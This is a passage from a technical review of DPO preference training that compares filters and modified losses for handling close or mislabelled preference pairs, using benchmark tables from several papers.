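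Two probabilities of 0.9 combine to give 0.99, but 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.5, so one low probability is enough to move a pair well down the ranking. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models trained on the top 10% of UltraFeedback, about 6,000 pairs, scored 3 to 8 points higher on AlpacaEval than those trained on the full dataset. Implicit margins from Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters correlated strongly, which again suggests that a small model can do most of the ranking.

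A gain from using a tenth of the data is hard to explain if every pair is useful. However, the gain does not show that close pairs are the problem, because a filter this strict also removes pairs with reversed labels and tens of thousands of ordinary pairs.

### Removing only the reversed pairs

The best evidence on general capabilities comes from a milder filter. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, scored five public preference datasets with a reward model and dropped every pair in which the rejected response scored higher. In four of the datasets, including UltraFeedback, the reward model agreed with only 70% to 80% of the labels. They then trained two models on each dataset with and without those pairs, using the same settings throughout. The figures are averages over 14 tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following, maths and programming:

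| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B, all pairs | Llama-3.1-8B, filtered | Qwen-2.5-7B, all pairs | Qwen-2.5-7B, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 54.94 | 59.56 | 60.48 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 52.85 | 58.39 | 59.04 |
| ORPO | 52.09 | 52.96 | 58.52 | 59.09 |
| HelpSteer | 50.44 | 51.36 | 57.02 | 58.56 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 50.62 | 58.11 | 58.82 |

Filtering raised the average in all ten comparisons, which is unlikely to have happened by chance. The gains were small, between 0.5 and 1.5 points, and Djuhera and colleagues compared each filtered dataset with the full one, not with a randomly shortened one.

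Before DPO, the two models averaged 50.09 and 56.55. None of the five unfiltered datasets lowered either average, even with their close pairs and reversed labels. Training on UltraFeedback, which had lowered Mistral's GSM8K score by 10 points, raised Llama's from 76.2 to 78.5 and Qwen's from 71.3 to 74.9. These runs used a length-normalised version of DPO, which may partly explain the difference from Mistral's result.

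This filter has a threshold of zero, so it keeps a pair with a reward gap of 0.01 and drops one with a gap of −3. The results therefore support removing wrong labels more than removing close pairs. Mislabelled pairs and close pairs overlap, since labelling errors are concentrated where the gap is small, but a tie still has an even chance of being kept.

Djuhera and colleagues also ran into the side effect that lowered Selective DPO's maths scores. When they built a mixture of all five datasets using this filter alone, both models did worse than when trained on unfiltered TuluDPO, and Qwen's GSM8K score was 70.1 instead of 76.8. The same filter had improved every dataset separately, so the drop more likely came from the balance of subjects in the mixture. A stricter recipe, which also screened for prompt quality and for a high reward on the chosen response, left 170,000 pairs, and the models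 averaged 54.16 and 60.48. They then put back 17,000 maths and programming pairs and 3,000 pairs on information-seeking and reasoning, some with prompts of only average quality. The averages rose to 56.04 and 62.05, and both GSM8K scores passed 82.

Restoring 20,000 pairs that the stricter recipe had excluded raised Llama's average by more than the recipe itself had raised it over TuluDPO. A developer who filters by any score should check afterwards which subjects the filter has removed.

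### Filters in working recipes

Two recent projects used filters to build a product-like system, but neither isolates the filter's effect, so they are better evidence of how developers use filters than of whether the filters work.

*DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Dharma-AI trained small models to transcribe Brazilian documents. The team collected five transcriptions of each of 23,726 pages and had a large model score them from 0 to 1,000 on four criteria. Each page yielded ten possible pairs, for a total of 237,260. A filter that drew on Selective DPO and on checks of the reward margin kept 49,170 of them (21%).

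The team deliberately made an exception for responses that repeat a phrase until they hit the length limit, which models of this kind sometimes produce. It kept these as rejected responses whenever it could. After DPO, one 3-billion-parameter model got stuck on 1 of 496 test pages, down from 8, and its transcription score rose slightly, from 0.917 to 0.921. A filter based only on difficulty or quality gaps might have discarded those pairs.

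Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, trained a short learnable prefix that makes an existing model safer. They scored each response for risk, with low scores meaning safe, and kept a pair only if the two scores differed by a minimum amount and the chosen response scored below a risk limit. With a minimum gap of 0.3 and a limit of 0.2, for example, these rules would exclude two refusals with risks of 0.05 and 0.10 because their scores are too close. They would also exclude a pair with risks of 0.5 and 0.9 because the chosen response is still harmful.

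The second rule addresses a weakness of every gap filter, which is that the better response in a pair can still be bad even when the gap is wide.

### The gap or the chosen response?

Researchers disagree about how much that weakness matters. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* ranks the quality of the chosen response as the most important factor. If that is right, a gap filter may work partly because pairs with wide gaps tend to have better chosen responses, though not always good ones.

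Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, found otherwise for reasoning. They trained Nemotron-8B, a model already good at maths, on two sets of pairs. In the first, DeepSeek-R1 wrote both solutions and the chosen one was verified as correct. In the second, the chosen solution came from a weak 7-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a weaker 3-billion-parameter model, with no check on the answers. DPO improved the model about equally with either set. SFT on the weak model's solutions made it worse, so the improvement from DPO must have come from the difference between the solutions in each pair.

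Lee and colleagues then tested a gap filter. A judge model rated 16,500 pairs on five aspects of reasoning, such as whether each step follows from the last. Separately for each aspect, they kept the 5,000 pairs with the widest gap in ratings. On hard maths problems, the models trained on these selections all scored within 0.65 points of the 60% achieved with the full set. Training on just 1,000 pairs still raised the original model's score by up to 2.3 points.

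Leaving out the 11,500 narrower pairs barely changed the score. If those pairs had been damaging the model's reasoning, removing them should have raised the score clearly, so they look redundant rather than harmful. However, this is a weak test of the claim about close pairs. The chosen solutions came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 3-billion-parameter model, so few of the pairs can have been very close.

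Another experiment used pairs that a simple filter would throw out. Lee and colleagues had one 4-billion-parameter model write all the solutions to 3,500 problems, then paired them in every combination of right and wrong answers. The original model scored 71.1% on maths. Training on pairs with a right answer chosen over a wrong one raised this to 73.0%, while pairs with two wrong answers gave the smallest gain, to 71.9%. Pairs with two right answers, and even pairs with the wrong answer chosen over the right one, gave scores between these.

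Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit comes from the quality of the reasoning, regardless of the final answer. The reversed pairs cast some doubt on this, since a wrong answer will usually have worse reasoning too. Some of the gain may come from DPO itself, for instance by concentrating probability on answers the model already favoured. Either way, dropping every pair whose answers are both right or both wrong would discard usable data. But not all such pairs are safe. Accuracy fell in the experiment with shortened solutions, where many pairs also had two right answers.

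### Losing the finest distinctions

The main objection to filtering is that the closest pairs can provide the most precise training signal. The two pencil answers differ in one number, so a model that learns to order them has to learn the arithmetic. If a pair includes a giggling response, the model can learn to distinguish the responses by tone instead. The DCRM score mentioned earlier is based on the same idea.

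Defenders of filtering reply that small models can't learn such distinctions, so the pairs only do harm. The results for the three sizes of Qwen support this for pairs with a high validation loss, but not for pairs with similar wording. The 4-billion-parameter model in Yuan's study easily learned the 171 pairs that differ only in a tool's name, and a filter on edit distance or text embeddings would have removed them all.

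The reply therefore supports filtering out pairs that a particular model fails to learn from, but not filtering out pairs because their responses are similar. A sum that is too hard for a 3-billion-parameter model may be the right difficulty for a 14-billion-parameter model, so instead of deleting pairs permanently, it makes more sense to store each pair's score with the dataset and choose a new cut-off for each model.

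## Changing the training loss

A developer can change the loss instead of relabeling or discarding close pairs. DPO pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with equal weight. In the earlier example, with squared gradient lengths of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, this lowers the chosen response's log-probability by 1 unit and the rejected response's by 4. Most alternative losses change the balance between the two pushes. Others apply the loss to fewer tokens or give close pairs a different kind of training.

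Changing only the function that turns the margin into a loss would not be enough. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) examines a family of losses, including DPO and IPO, that depend only on the difference between how much the two responses' log-probabilities have changed from the reference model. It proves that, under mild assumptions, any such loss that brings the model closer to human preferences on prompts where the reference model does badly must also move it away from them on prompts where the reference model was already optimal. This resembles an alignment tax, but the theorem is about distance from human preferences, not benchmark scores.

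### Adding an SFT term

The simplest change is to add an SFT loss on the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$$

The new term pushes up the likelihood of the chosen response regardless of the rejected one, so the theorem no longer applies. Pang and colleagues note that the Llama 3 report also suggests using such terms to counter likelihood displacement.

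Let $w$ be the strength of the extra push relative to DPO's own push. In the example, the chosen response changes by $4(1+w)-5$ and the rejected one by $5(1+w)-9$:

| Relative weight $w$ | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (DPO) | −1 | −4 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 0 | −2.75 | 2.75 |
| 0.5 | +1 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | +2.2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 1 | +3 | +1 | 2 |

When $w$ is above 0.25, the chosen response becomes more likely. Above 0.8, the rejected one does too, because the same coupling means that the extra weight on the chosen response also raises the rejected one. The range between these values narrows as the two gradients become more similar. If they point in exactly the same direction and have lengths of 2 and 2.1, the probabilities of both responses stop falling at $w=0.05$, and any higher weight raises both.

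A fixed $\lambda$ that is right at the start of training can also become too strong later, because DPO's push weakens as the margin grows, which raises $w$. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.025$, $w$ starts at 0.5. If the gradients stayed the same, it would reach 0.8 at a margin of 0.79 and 3 at a margin of 2.4, where the gap would stop growing.

Measurements of displacement are consistent with this picture. Yuan and colleagues trained models on the TL;DR summaries with four losses that favour the chosen response, including CPO, which drops the reference model and adds a fixed SFT term. Chosen responses became steadily more likely with all four. In their work on disentangled dynamics, Chen and colleagues found that CPO often overcorrected in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, making both the chosen and rejected responses more likely. That would be a poor outcome if the rejected responses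 were unsafe.

The evidence that adding an SFT term protects capability is mixed. In the *ChainPrune* experiment, the term restored the accuracy that the model had lost under DPO on two maths tests. In Yuan's study of company filings, it kept the likelihood of chosen responses steady, but the model still lost 30 points at routing requests. The SFT term counteracts gradient entanglement, but DPO still pushes down the likelihood of rejected responses, so squeezing can continue.

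### DPOP and Cal-DPO

DPOP, short for DPO-Positive, adds a penalty only when the chosen response has become less likely than it was under the reference model. Pal and colleagues proposed it in 2024 after finding that chosen responses lost probability in pairs with a small edit distance. Write $\Delta^+$ and $\Delta^-$ for the changes in the two log-probabilities since the reference model. As Pang and colleagues restate it, the loss is

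$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta^+-\Delta^--\lambda\max(0,-\Delta^+)\big]\Big)$$

In the first worked example of DPO, two very different outcomes had the same loss of 0.371. DPOP with $\lambda=5$ gives them different losses. When the chosen response gained 4 in log-probability, the penalty is zero and the loss stays at 0.371. When it lost 5, the loss rises to 1.87, above the 0.693 before training.

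While the penalty is active, the ratio of the upward push to the downward one stays at $1+\lambda$, whereas with a fixed SFT term it drifts. But at $\lambda = 5$ the ratio is 6, far above the 1.8 at which the rejected response in the example starts to rise. The penalty switches off as soon as the chosen response regains its reference probability, so for a single pair, the chosen response should hover around that level. The steady rise that Yuan and colleagues saw on TL;DR may come from pairs affecting each other.

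Cal-DPO adds a calibration term that pulls the implicit rewards towards a fixed target. A response's implicit reward is $\beta$ times the change in its log-probability since the reference model, so the target limits how far the margin can grow. This should reduce squeezing as well as entanglement. In tests on Pythia-410M, Mouiche and Bahi found that Cal-DPO made chosen responses slightly more likely, whereas ordinary DPO made them much less likely.

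### Weakening the push on the rejected response

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's part of the margin by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Shift}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta^+-f\,\Delta^-\big]\Big)$$

In the example, the chosen response changes by $4-5f$ and the rejected one by $5-9f$. As $f$ decreases from 1, the chosen response stops falling at $f=0.8$, and the rejected one starts rising below about $f=0.56$. A factor of 0.95 only reduces the chosen response's fall from 1 to 0.75.

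Yang and colleagues prove that this help usually makes the gap between the chosen and rejected responses grow less than it does under ordinary DPO. After one step, the chosen response's advantage over DPO is proportional to $(1-f)\langle g^+,g^-\rangle$. The difference in the gap is proportional to $(1-f)(\langle g^+,g^-\rangle-\|g^-\|^2)$, which is usually negative. At $f=0.8$ in the example, the chosen response ends 1 unit higher than under DPO, but the gap grows by 2.2 instead of 3.

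They checked both signs on UltraFeedback's test set, using Llama-3-8B after SFT. The inner product was positive for 71.4% of the pairs, and the second quantity was negative for 81.7%. In the remaining 28.6% of pairs, lowering the probability of the rejected response doesn't lower that of the chosen one and normally raises it, so a factor below 1 is counterproductive.

The factor also lets the model reduce the loss by making both responses more likely if $f$ is below 1, or less likely if $f$ is above 1, because raising both log-probabilities by $t$ changes the margin in the loss by $\beta(1-f)t$. When Yang and colleagues tried $f=1.05$, Llama-3-8B soon produced unreadable text.

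DPO-Shift also changes the effect of pairs with identical responses. Yang and colleagues give an example from UltraFeedback in which both responses are "Female." The two responses cancel under DPO, so the pair has no effect, but under DPO-Shift a fraction $1-f$ of the upward push remains and the pair acts as a weak SFT example.

In a full training run on UltraFeedback, $f=0.95$ had a much larger effect than expected from the one-step formula. The reported perplexity on chosen test responses was 4.5 after DPO-Shift and 19.0 after DPO, which corresponds to typical token probabilities of about 0.22 and 0.05.

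The effect on answer quality was less clear. Yang and colleagues used MT-Bench, in which a judge model scores answers to multi-turn questions out of 10. They tried 16 fixed or gradually changing values of $f$. Seven scored higher than DPO on Llama-3-8B, and three did on Qwen2-7B. The strongest factor, 0.5, lowered the scores by 0.4 and 0.7 points. In a separate comparison, DPO-Shift beat DPO when $f$ was close to 1. But the judge also scored answers on how close they were to a reference answer from the dataset, which favours a method designed to keep chosen responses likely. Yang and colleagues did not test general capabilities.

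#### Gradient-Gated DPO

A constant factor weakens useful pushes along with harmful ones. Mouiche and Bahi weaken the push only when the rejected response is already unlikely, which is where the squeezing account places the damage. Their method, Gradient-Gated DPO, replaces $f$ with a gate computed separately for each pair:

$$g=\sigma\big(\alpha(s-\tau)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities under the current model. With the default settings, $\alpha=50$ and $\tau=0.10$, the gate works almost like a switch:

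| Mean token probability of the rejected response | Gate value |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.99 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 |

The gate also keeps the push on the chosen response strong for longer, because it lowers the margin in the loss when the rejected response has lost probability. Suppose the chosen response has lost 5 in log-probability and the rejected one 13, and the gate is 0.08. With $\beta=0.1$, the gate lowers the margin from 0.8 to −0.4. It raises the weight on the chosen response from 0.31 to 0.60 and lowers the weight on the rejected one from 0.31 to 0.05.

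Mouiche and Bahi compared several losses on Pythia-410M, using a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. The figures are changes in log-probability since SFT:

| Loss | Chosen | Rejected | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | −25.40 | −25.07 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 |
| Gradient-Gated DPO | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |

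IPO, Cal-DPO and the gate all limit how far the push continues, and all three prevented most of the damage. DPO-Shift weakens the push by the same proportion throughout and barely helped. Yang and colleagues, however, measured a large improvement with DPO-Shift. They trained for one pass over the data, while Mouiche and Bahi trained for five or six, which may partly explain the conflicting results. The models and datasets also differed.

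The gated loss made chosen responses more likely in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. On LLaMA-7B, however, ordinary DPO caused almost no displacement. A token-level version of the gate uses the 10th percentile of the token probabilities instead of their mean. It gave similar results, even though its default settings leave at least 44% of the push in place.

The evidence on answer quality is limited. Two judge models preferred the gated models' answers in all 32 comparisons with ungated versions, with win rates of 52.0% to 68.7%. But all the comparisons used the same 30 prompts, so they are far from independent. Mouiche and Bahi leave tests on standard benchmarks to future work.

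### Balancing the two updates

In their work on disentangled dynamics, Chen and colleagues propose reward calibration, which adjusts both pushes. In the example, the chosen response rises and the rejected one falls if the chosen response's weight is between 1.25 and 1.8 times the rejected one's. Chen and colleagues aim for the geometric mean of these limits, which equals $\|g^-\|/\|g^+\|$, or 1.5 here. They multiply DPO's upward push by the square root of 1.5 and divide the downward push by the same number. The chosen response then gains 0.82 and the rejected one loses 1.22.

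Yuan and colleagues had already suggested this balance, which amounts to dividing each gradient by its norm. Length normalisation, as in the SimPO loss, is a cruder version that divides each log-probability by the number of tokens in the response. A rejected response twice as long as the chosen one therefore gets half the weight per unit of log-probability. This corrects for large gradients caused by long responses, but not for those caused by unlikely tokens.

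Measuring full gradients for every pair would be slow. Chen and colleagues therefore measure only the gradients of the output layer, or of the last added weights in LoRA-style training, and smooth the ratio with a running average. This lengthened a Mistral-7B run from about 11 hours to 11.4. But the running average bases each pair's correction on recent pairs. A very close pair has a narrow range of safe ratios, and the shared correction can easily fall outside that range.

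Calibration is one of the few loss changes with published results on displacement, answer quality and capability. It more often kept the likelihood of the chosen response steady while that of the rejected response fell, usually after a short initial phase. Pythia-2.8B trained with calibrated DPO won 70.6% of AlpacaEval comparisons against ordinary DPO.

The largest reported gain in capability is doubtful. On Mistral-7B, calibration appears to raise DPO's average over six tests by 12.2 points. The last column of the table shows DDRO, another preference loss, without calibration:

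| Test | DPO | Calibrated DPO | DDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 11.66 | 30.31 | 11.66 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 29.12 | 44.83 | 29.12 |
| ARC | 22.70 | 60.92 | 22.70 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 41.53 | 41.67 | 35.71 |
| MATH | 2.93 | 2.70 | 0.00 |
| GSM8K | 37.60 | 38.21 | 0.00 |

The DPO column probably mixes results from different models or evaluations. Its scores on three tests are identical to DDRO's, which could happen if both models were broken and always picked the same option letter. The DDRO model does look broken, since it solved no maths problems, but a broken model could not have solved the 37.6% of GSM8K reported for DPO. On the other three tests, calibration changed the scores by between −0.23 and +0.61 points.

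When Chen and colleagues calibrated DPO, every score on Qwen2.5-7B changed by less than a point. The results on Pythia-2.8B are more encouraging. ARC rose from 34.0 to between 37.5 and 38.3 in five runs with different smoothing, although all five share one uncalibrated run as their baseline. These comparisons are between two versions of DPO, so they don't show whether ordinary DPO had reduced the models' capabilities.

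### Training only on the tokens that differ

When two responses have nearly the same wording, a loss could leave out the words they share. In the earlier calculation, the chosen response gained 1 at the differing word but lost 0.06 at each shared word after it. With 20 such words, the net change is −0.2. If the loss skips the shared words, the gain of 1 remains.

The token gradients that Yuan and colleagues measured in GPT-2 support the idea. Sparse Preference Optimization uses a mask to select tokens and a penalty to keep the selection small. TIS-DPO gives each token its own weight, estimated by comparing the predictions of two contrasting models.

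This mask only addresses similar wording. The two burglary refusals share no words, so the mask would not affect them even if their hidden embeddings were close. The simple calculation also ignores that, in a real network, training on the differing word changes the probabilities of the shared words, because they depend on the same parameters. The closest evidence on capability is the small gain in maths accuracy, described earlier, that Deng and colleagues got by reducing GRPO's penalty only on harmful tokens.

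### MixDPO: SFT for the closest pairs

MixDPO, from Pang and colleagues, doesn't train the model against the rejected response in close pairs. It sorts the pairs from the widest rating gap to the narrowest, trains with DPO on those with a gap of at least 0.5, and then trains with SFT on the chosen responses of the remaining 10% to 12%. If ratings come in half points, these remaining pairs are all ties. An arbitrary label does little harm here, because SFT on either of two equally good responses is reasonable and doesn't penalize the other. But if both responses are bad, the model learns to imitate a bad one.

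MixDPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO on both LLaMA-3-8B (14.4% against 9.4%) and Mistral-7B (7.7% against 5.1%). On Arena-Hard, it scored lower than DPO with LLaMA (16.6% against 20.4%) and slightly higher with Mistral (10.2% against 10.0%).

The gain depends heavily on the threshold. These are AlpacaEval win rates for LLaMA-3-8B:

| Pairs that get SFT instead of DPO | Length-controlled | Ordinary |
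|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary DPO) | 9.37% | 16.77% |
| Gap below 0.5 (10–12%) | 14.42% | 36.65% |
| Gap below 1.0 (31%) | 6.48% | 25.47% |
| Gap below 1.5 (50%) | 3.80% | 2.61% |
| Model before DPO | 3.73% | 10.19% |

With half of the data in the SFT stage, the length-controlled win rate is about the same as before DPO, and the ordinary win rate is much lower. Too much SFT on UltraFeedback's chosen responses seems to be harmful. When Pang and colleagues trained on all of them with SFT alone, the length-controlled win rate was 0.27%. They suggest that the dataset's responses are better suited to comparison than to imitation. The SFT stage also comes last in MixDPO, so a long one can undo what the model learned from DPO.

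A small SFT stage may help by shortening answers. It clearly raised the length-controlled win rate, but not the ordinary win rate, compared with simply discarding the closest pairs. Pang and colleagues likewise credit SFT with counteracting DPO's tendency towards long answers.

One of their tests gives unusually direct evidence about close pairs. To simulate rating errors, they swapped the closest 10% of pairs with the next-closest 10%. Each stage kept the same amount of data, but DPO now trained on the closest pairs and SFT on slightly clearer ones. The length-controlled win rate fell from 14.4% to 8.7%. This suggests that ties either help DPO less than pairs with even a small rating gap do, or harm it. However, the swap also changed the SFT texts, and the figures come from single training runs.

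Pang and colleagues also selected the close pairs by reward-model scores and by embedding distance. These gave length-controlled win rates of 7.1% and 8.8%, well below the 14.4% from the rating gap. But the runs with these two measures used a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, a tenth of the main run's, so the comparison doesn't show that ratings are the better measure. When they trained LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on another dataset, the results were about equal, at 29.0% with reward scores and 29.5% with ratings.

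MixDPO avoids both entanglement and squeezing on the pairs it sends to SFT. Pang and colleagues measured answer quality and capability, including Mistral's GSM8K score, which stayed at its pre-DPO level. They did not report the log-probabilities of chosen responses, so it is unclear whether less displacement explains the gains.

### ComPO: testing random changes

ComPO (Comparison-based Preference Optimization) comes from a different team, the Chen and colleagues who measure closeness by the log-probability gap. It doesn't compute a gradient for close pairs. Instead, it makes many small random changes to the model and checks what each one does to the two responses:

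1. Train with DPO on the pairs whose log-probability gap is above 3.
2. Take a small batch of the remaining pairs and freeze everything except the model's output layer.
3. Draw 1,600 to 1,800 random directions and shift the output weights slightly along each in turn.
4. Count a direction as a success if it makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely.
5. Add up the successful directions, subtract the others, and set the smallest entries of the result to zero. In the main experiments, this leaves about 1% of the output layer's weights to update.
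6. Take a step in that direction, scaled by the share of successes. If 20% or fewer succeeded, skip the batch.

Step 6 skips pairs whose two gradients point in similar directions. For very small shifts and a single pair, a random direction succeeds with probability $\theta/360°$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients. This probability is 25% for gradients at right angles and only 9% for the example with a cosine of 0.83. The 20% threshold therefore excludes any pair whose gradients have a cosine above about 0.31, so ComPO works partly by filtering out the most entangled pairs.

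Chen and colleagues report between 242 and 591 successes for ten close pairs. If they used 1,600 directions, their default for Mistral-7B, the success shares range from 15% to 37%, and three of the ten pairs fall below the threshold. These shares also raise a problem for the paper's convergence proof, which assumes a smooth objective that improves exactly when a direction succeeds. Such an objective would normally improve along about half of all small random directions, so the shares should be near 50%.

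For pairs above the threshold, symmetry gives the average direction of the step before small entries are removed:

$$\frac{g^+}{\|g^+\|}-\frac{g^-}{\|g^-\|}$$

This is the same balance that reward calibration aims for, and for small steps it always makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. ComPO estimates it from a sample that is very small relative to the output layer's roughly 130 million weights. Freezing the other layers offers partial protection because it keeps the hidden embeddings from moving, and in the theory of Razin and colleagues, that movement is one way the chosen response can lose probability. But when responses are longer than one token, DPO's updates to the output layer can also lower that probability, and those updates produce the terms behind the CHES score.

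The evidence on displacement is limited to one pair for each of two models. In one trial on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the chosen response's log-probability rose from −46.761 to −46.728 and the rejected response's fell from −47.410 to −47.520. Both changes are in the right direction but small.

For answer quality, Chen and colleagues compared ordinary DPO, DPO without the close pairs, and DPO without them followed by ComPO on just 100 of them. The figures are length-controlled win rates:

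| Model | DPO, all pairs | Without close pairs | Then ComPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Base | 9.71% | 9.41% | 11.66% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 24.14% | 23.89% | 26.17% |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 4.14% | 4.28% | 5.39% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32.59% | 32.92% | 35.79% |

At least one of these gains looks larger than it is. The 26.17% for Mistral-7B-Instruct matches the best of five runs in a later test with the same settings. Those runs averaged 25.02% (standard deviation 0.91), less than a percentage point above DPO. The same model's Arena-Hard score fell from 14.4% to 10.5%, and Chen and colleagues suggest that its shorter answers are one reason. Using 300 close pairs instead of 100 made little difference.

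The 2026 version of the paper adds an online variant. The model answers unlabelled prompts during training, and the step size shrinks as its answers drift from what the reference model would write. The method also reuses batches that produced a successful step. On three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, the full online version raised the length-controlled win rate by 0.7 to 2.6 points over offline ComPO. The main experiments did not include MMLU, GSM8K or similar tests.

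ComPO uses little memory but a lot of computing time. It needed about 23 GB per GPU for Llama-3-8B, compared with 77 GB for DPO. Testing 600 directions on Mistral-7B took 50 seconds on 30 A40 GPUs. At that rate, 100 steps with 1,600 directions each would take about 3.7 hours, or 110 GPU-hours. Pang and colleagues needed about 5 GPU-hours, on faster H100s, to train on all of UltraFeedback.

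## Remedies compared on the same data

Most papers on close pairs compare one new remedy with ordinary DPO. Their models, data and judges differ, so nobody can rank the gains they report. A few experiments tested several remedies in the same setting, but their rankings conflict.

### Teaching a model to refuse

Razin and colleagues tried three ways to stop DPO from weakening refusals. They added an SFT term, switched to human-labelled pairs of a refusal and a compliant answer, or kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. The middle columns show the change in the log-probability of chosen responses:

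| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell by 26 and 41 points |
| DPO with SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |

With filtering, refusals rose although the chosen responses lost probability, in Llama as well as in Gemma.

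Razin and colleagues tuned the strength of the SFT term. They tried three strengths with three seeds each and used the strength with the highest refusal rate on the training prompts. For Gemma, this was the strongest setting they tried, so a stronger one might have done better.

The 5% that the filter keeps is only about 18 pairs, so with a batch size of 32, one pass over them is a single update, compared with 12 for the full set. Fewer updates could explain why refusals didn't fall, but not why they rose. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but above that refusals dropped again.

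Pairs of one refusal and one compliant answer tend to have low CHES scores, so it might also work to keep only the pairs whose two responses got different labels from the judge model. The comparison includes neither this simpler rule nor a random 5% of the pairs, so it is unclear how much the CHES score adds. All the test prompts were unsafe, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the test.

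### Following ordinary instructions

On general instructions the same kinds of remedy did worse than doing nothing. Pang and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B on UltraFeedback and measured AlpacaEval win rates:

| Training | Length-controlled | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 3.73% | 10.19% |
| DPO | 9.37% | 16.77% |
| DPO with SFT term | 4.25% | 8.45% |
| DPOP | 4.53% | 4.04% |
| Cal-DPO | 4.56% | 7.45% |
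| CHES filter, keeping 50% | 6.16% | 11.93% |
| CHES filter, keeping 90% | 8.13% | 13.91% |
| MixDPO | 14.42% | 36.65% |

One explanation is that displacement was mostly harmless here. If probability moves from one good answer to another, preventing the move gains nothing. The result for the milder CHES filter fits this explanation. The filter removed the 10% of pairs that should cause the most displacement, yet win rates fell slightly, by amounts that could be due to chance.

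The three modified losses may also have caused harm, because they all keep the probability of the chosen responses high, and UltraFeedback's chosen responses seem to be poor texts to imitate. MixDPO limits that risk by applying SFT only to the closest pairs.

The training settings are a third possible cause. The DPO model came from another project, and Pang and colleagues don't list the learning rates or the weights of the loss terms for the three losses they trained themselves. The stricter CHES filter also halved the number of updates, and no model was trained on a random half of the pairs for comparison. The paper describes the original CHES score rather than the length-normalised one. The original tends to keep pairs with a longer chosen response, which could teach the model to write longer responses.

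Benign displacement is the simplest interpretation of the table, but Pang and colleagues did not measure the probabilities of chosen responses. We therefore don't know how much displacement DPO caused in this setting, or whether the remedies reduced it.

A lower win rate did not mean a less capable model. Pang and colleagues also ran their six tests with checkable answers on several other methods, including CPO, which has a built-in SFT term:

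| Method | LLaMA win rate (length-controlled) | LLaMA test average | Mistral win rate (length-controlled) | Mistral test average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9.37% | 62.1 | 5.14% | 56.8 |
| CPO | 4.25% | 61.5 | 4.04% | 55.1 |
| KTO | 4.27% | 62.6 | 5.02% | 59.7 |
| SimPO | 6.77% | 62.6 | 4.30% | 57.7 |
| Selective DPO | 8.85% | 62.1 | 3.91% | 56.1 |
| MixDPO | 14.42% | 62.8 | 7.67% | 59.0 |

KTO had less than half DPO's win rate on LLaMA but a slightly higher test average, and on Mistral it had the highest average of any method tested. These tests did not include DPOP, Cal-DPO, DPO with an SFT term or the CHES filter, so they don't show whether the remedies designed to address displacement protect general capabilities.

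### When researchers test a rival's method

Selective DPO does far better in its developers' paper than in the MixDPO paper. The figures are length-controlled win rates:

| Model | Method | In the paper by Gao and colleagues | In the paper by Pang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | DPO | 18.2% | 9.37% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | SimPO | 22.0% | 6.77% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Selective DPO | 24.9% | 8.85% |
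| Mistral-7B | DPO | 15.1% | 5.14% |
| Mistral-7B | SimPO | 21.5% | 4.30% |
| Mistral-7B | Selective DPO | 27.1% | 3.91% |

On LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct the gap was much wider. Pang and colleagues report 3.25% for Selective DPO and 19.53% for DPO. Selective DPO's ordinary win rate was only 1.12%, or nine wins on 805 prompts, which suggests that the training run failed. Gao and colleagues had released validation losses for a different dataset, and Pang and colleagues do not explain how they ranked the pairs in this one.

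Changing the judge can reverse a ranking. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Pang and colleagues retrained the DPO and SimPO versions of Mistral. Gao and colleagues copied the scores that SimPO's developers had published, while Pang and colleagues generated new answers from the developers' released models. SimPO led DPO by 6.4 points with the standard GPT-4 Turbo judge and trailed it by 0.8 with GPT-4.1, although differences in how the answers were sampled may have contributed to the reversal.

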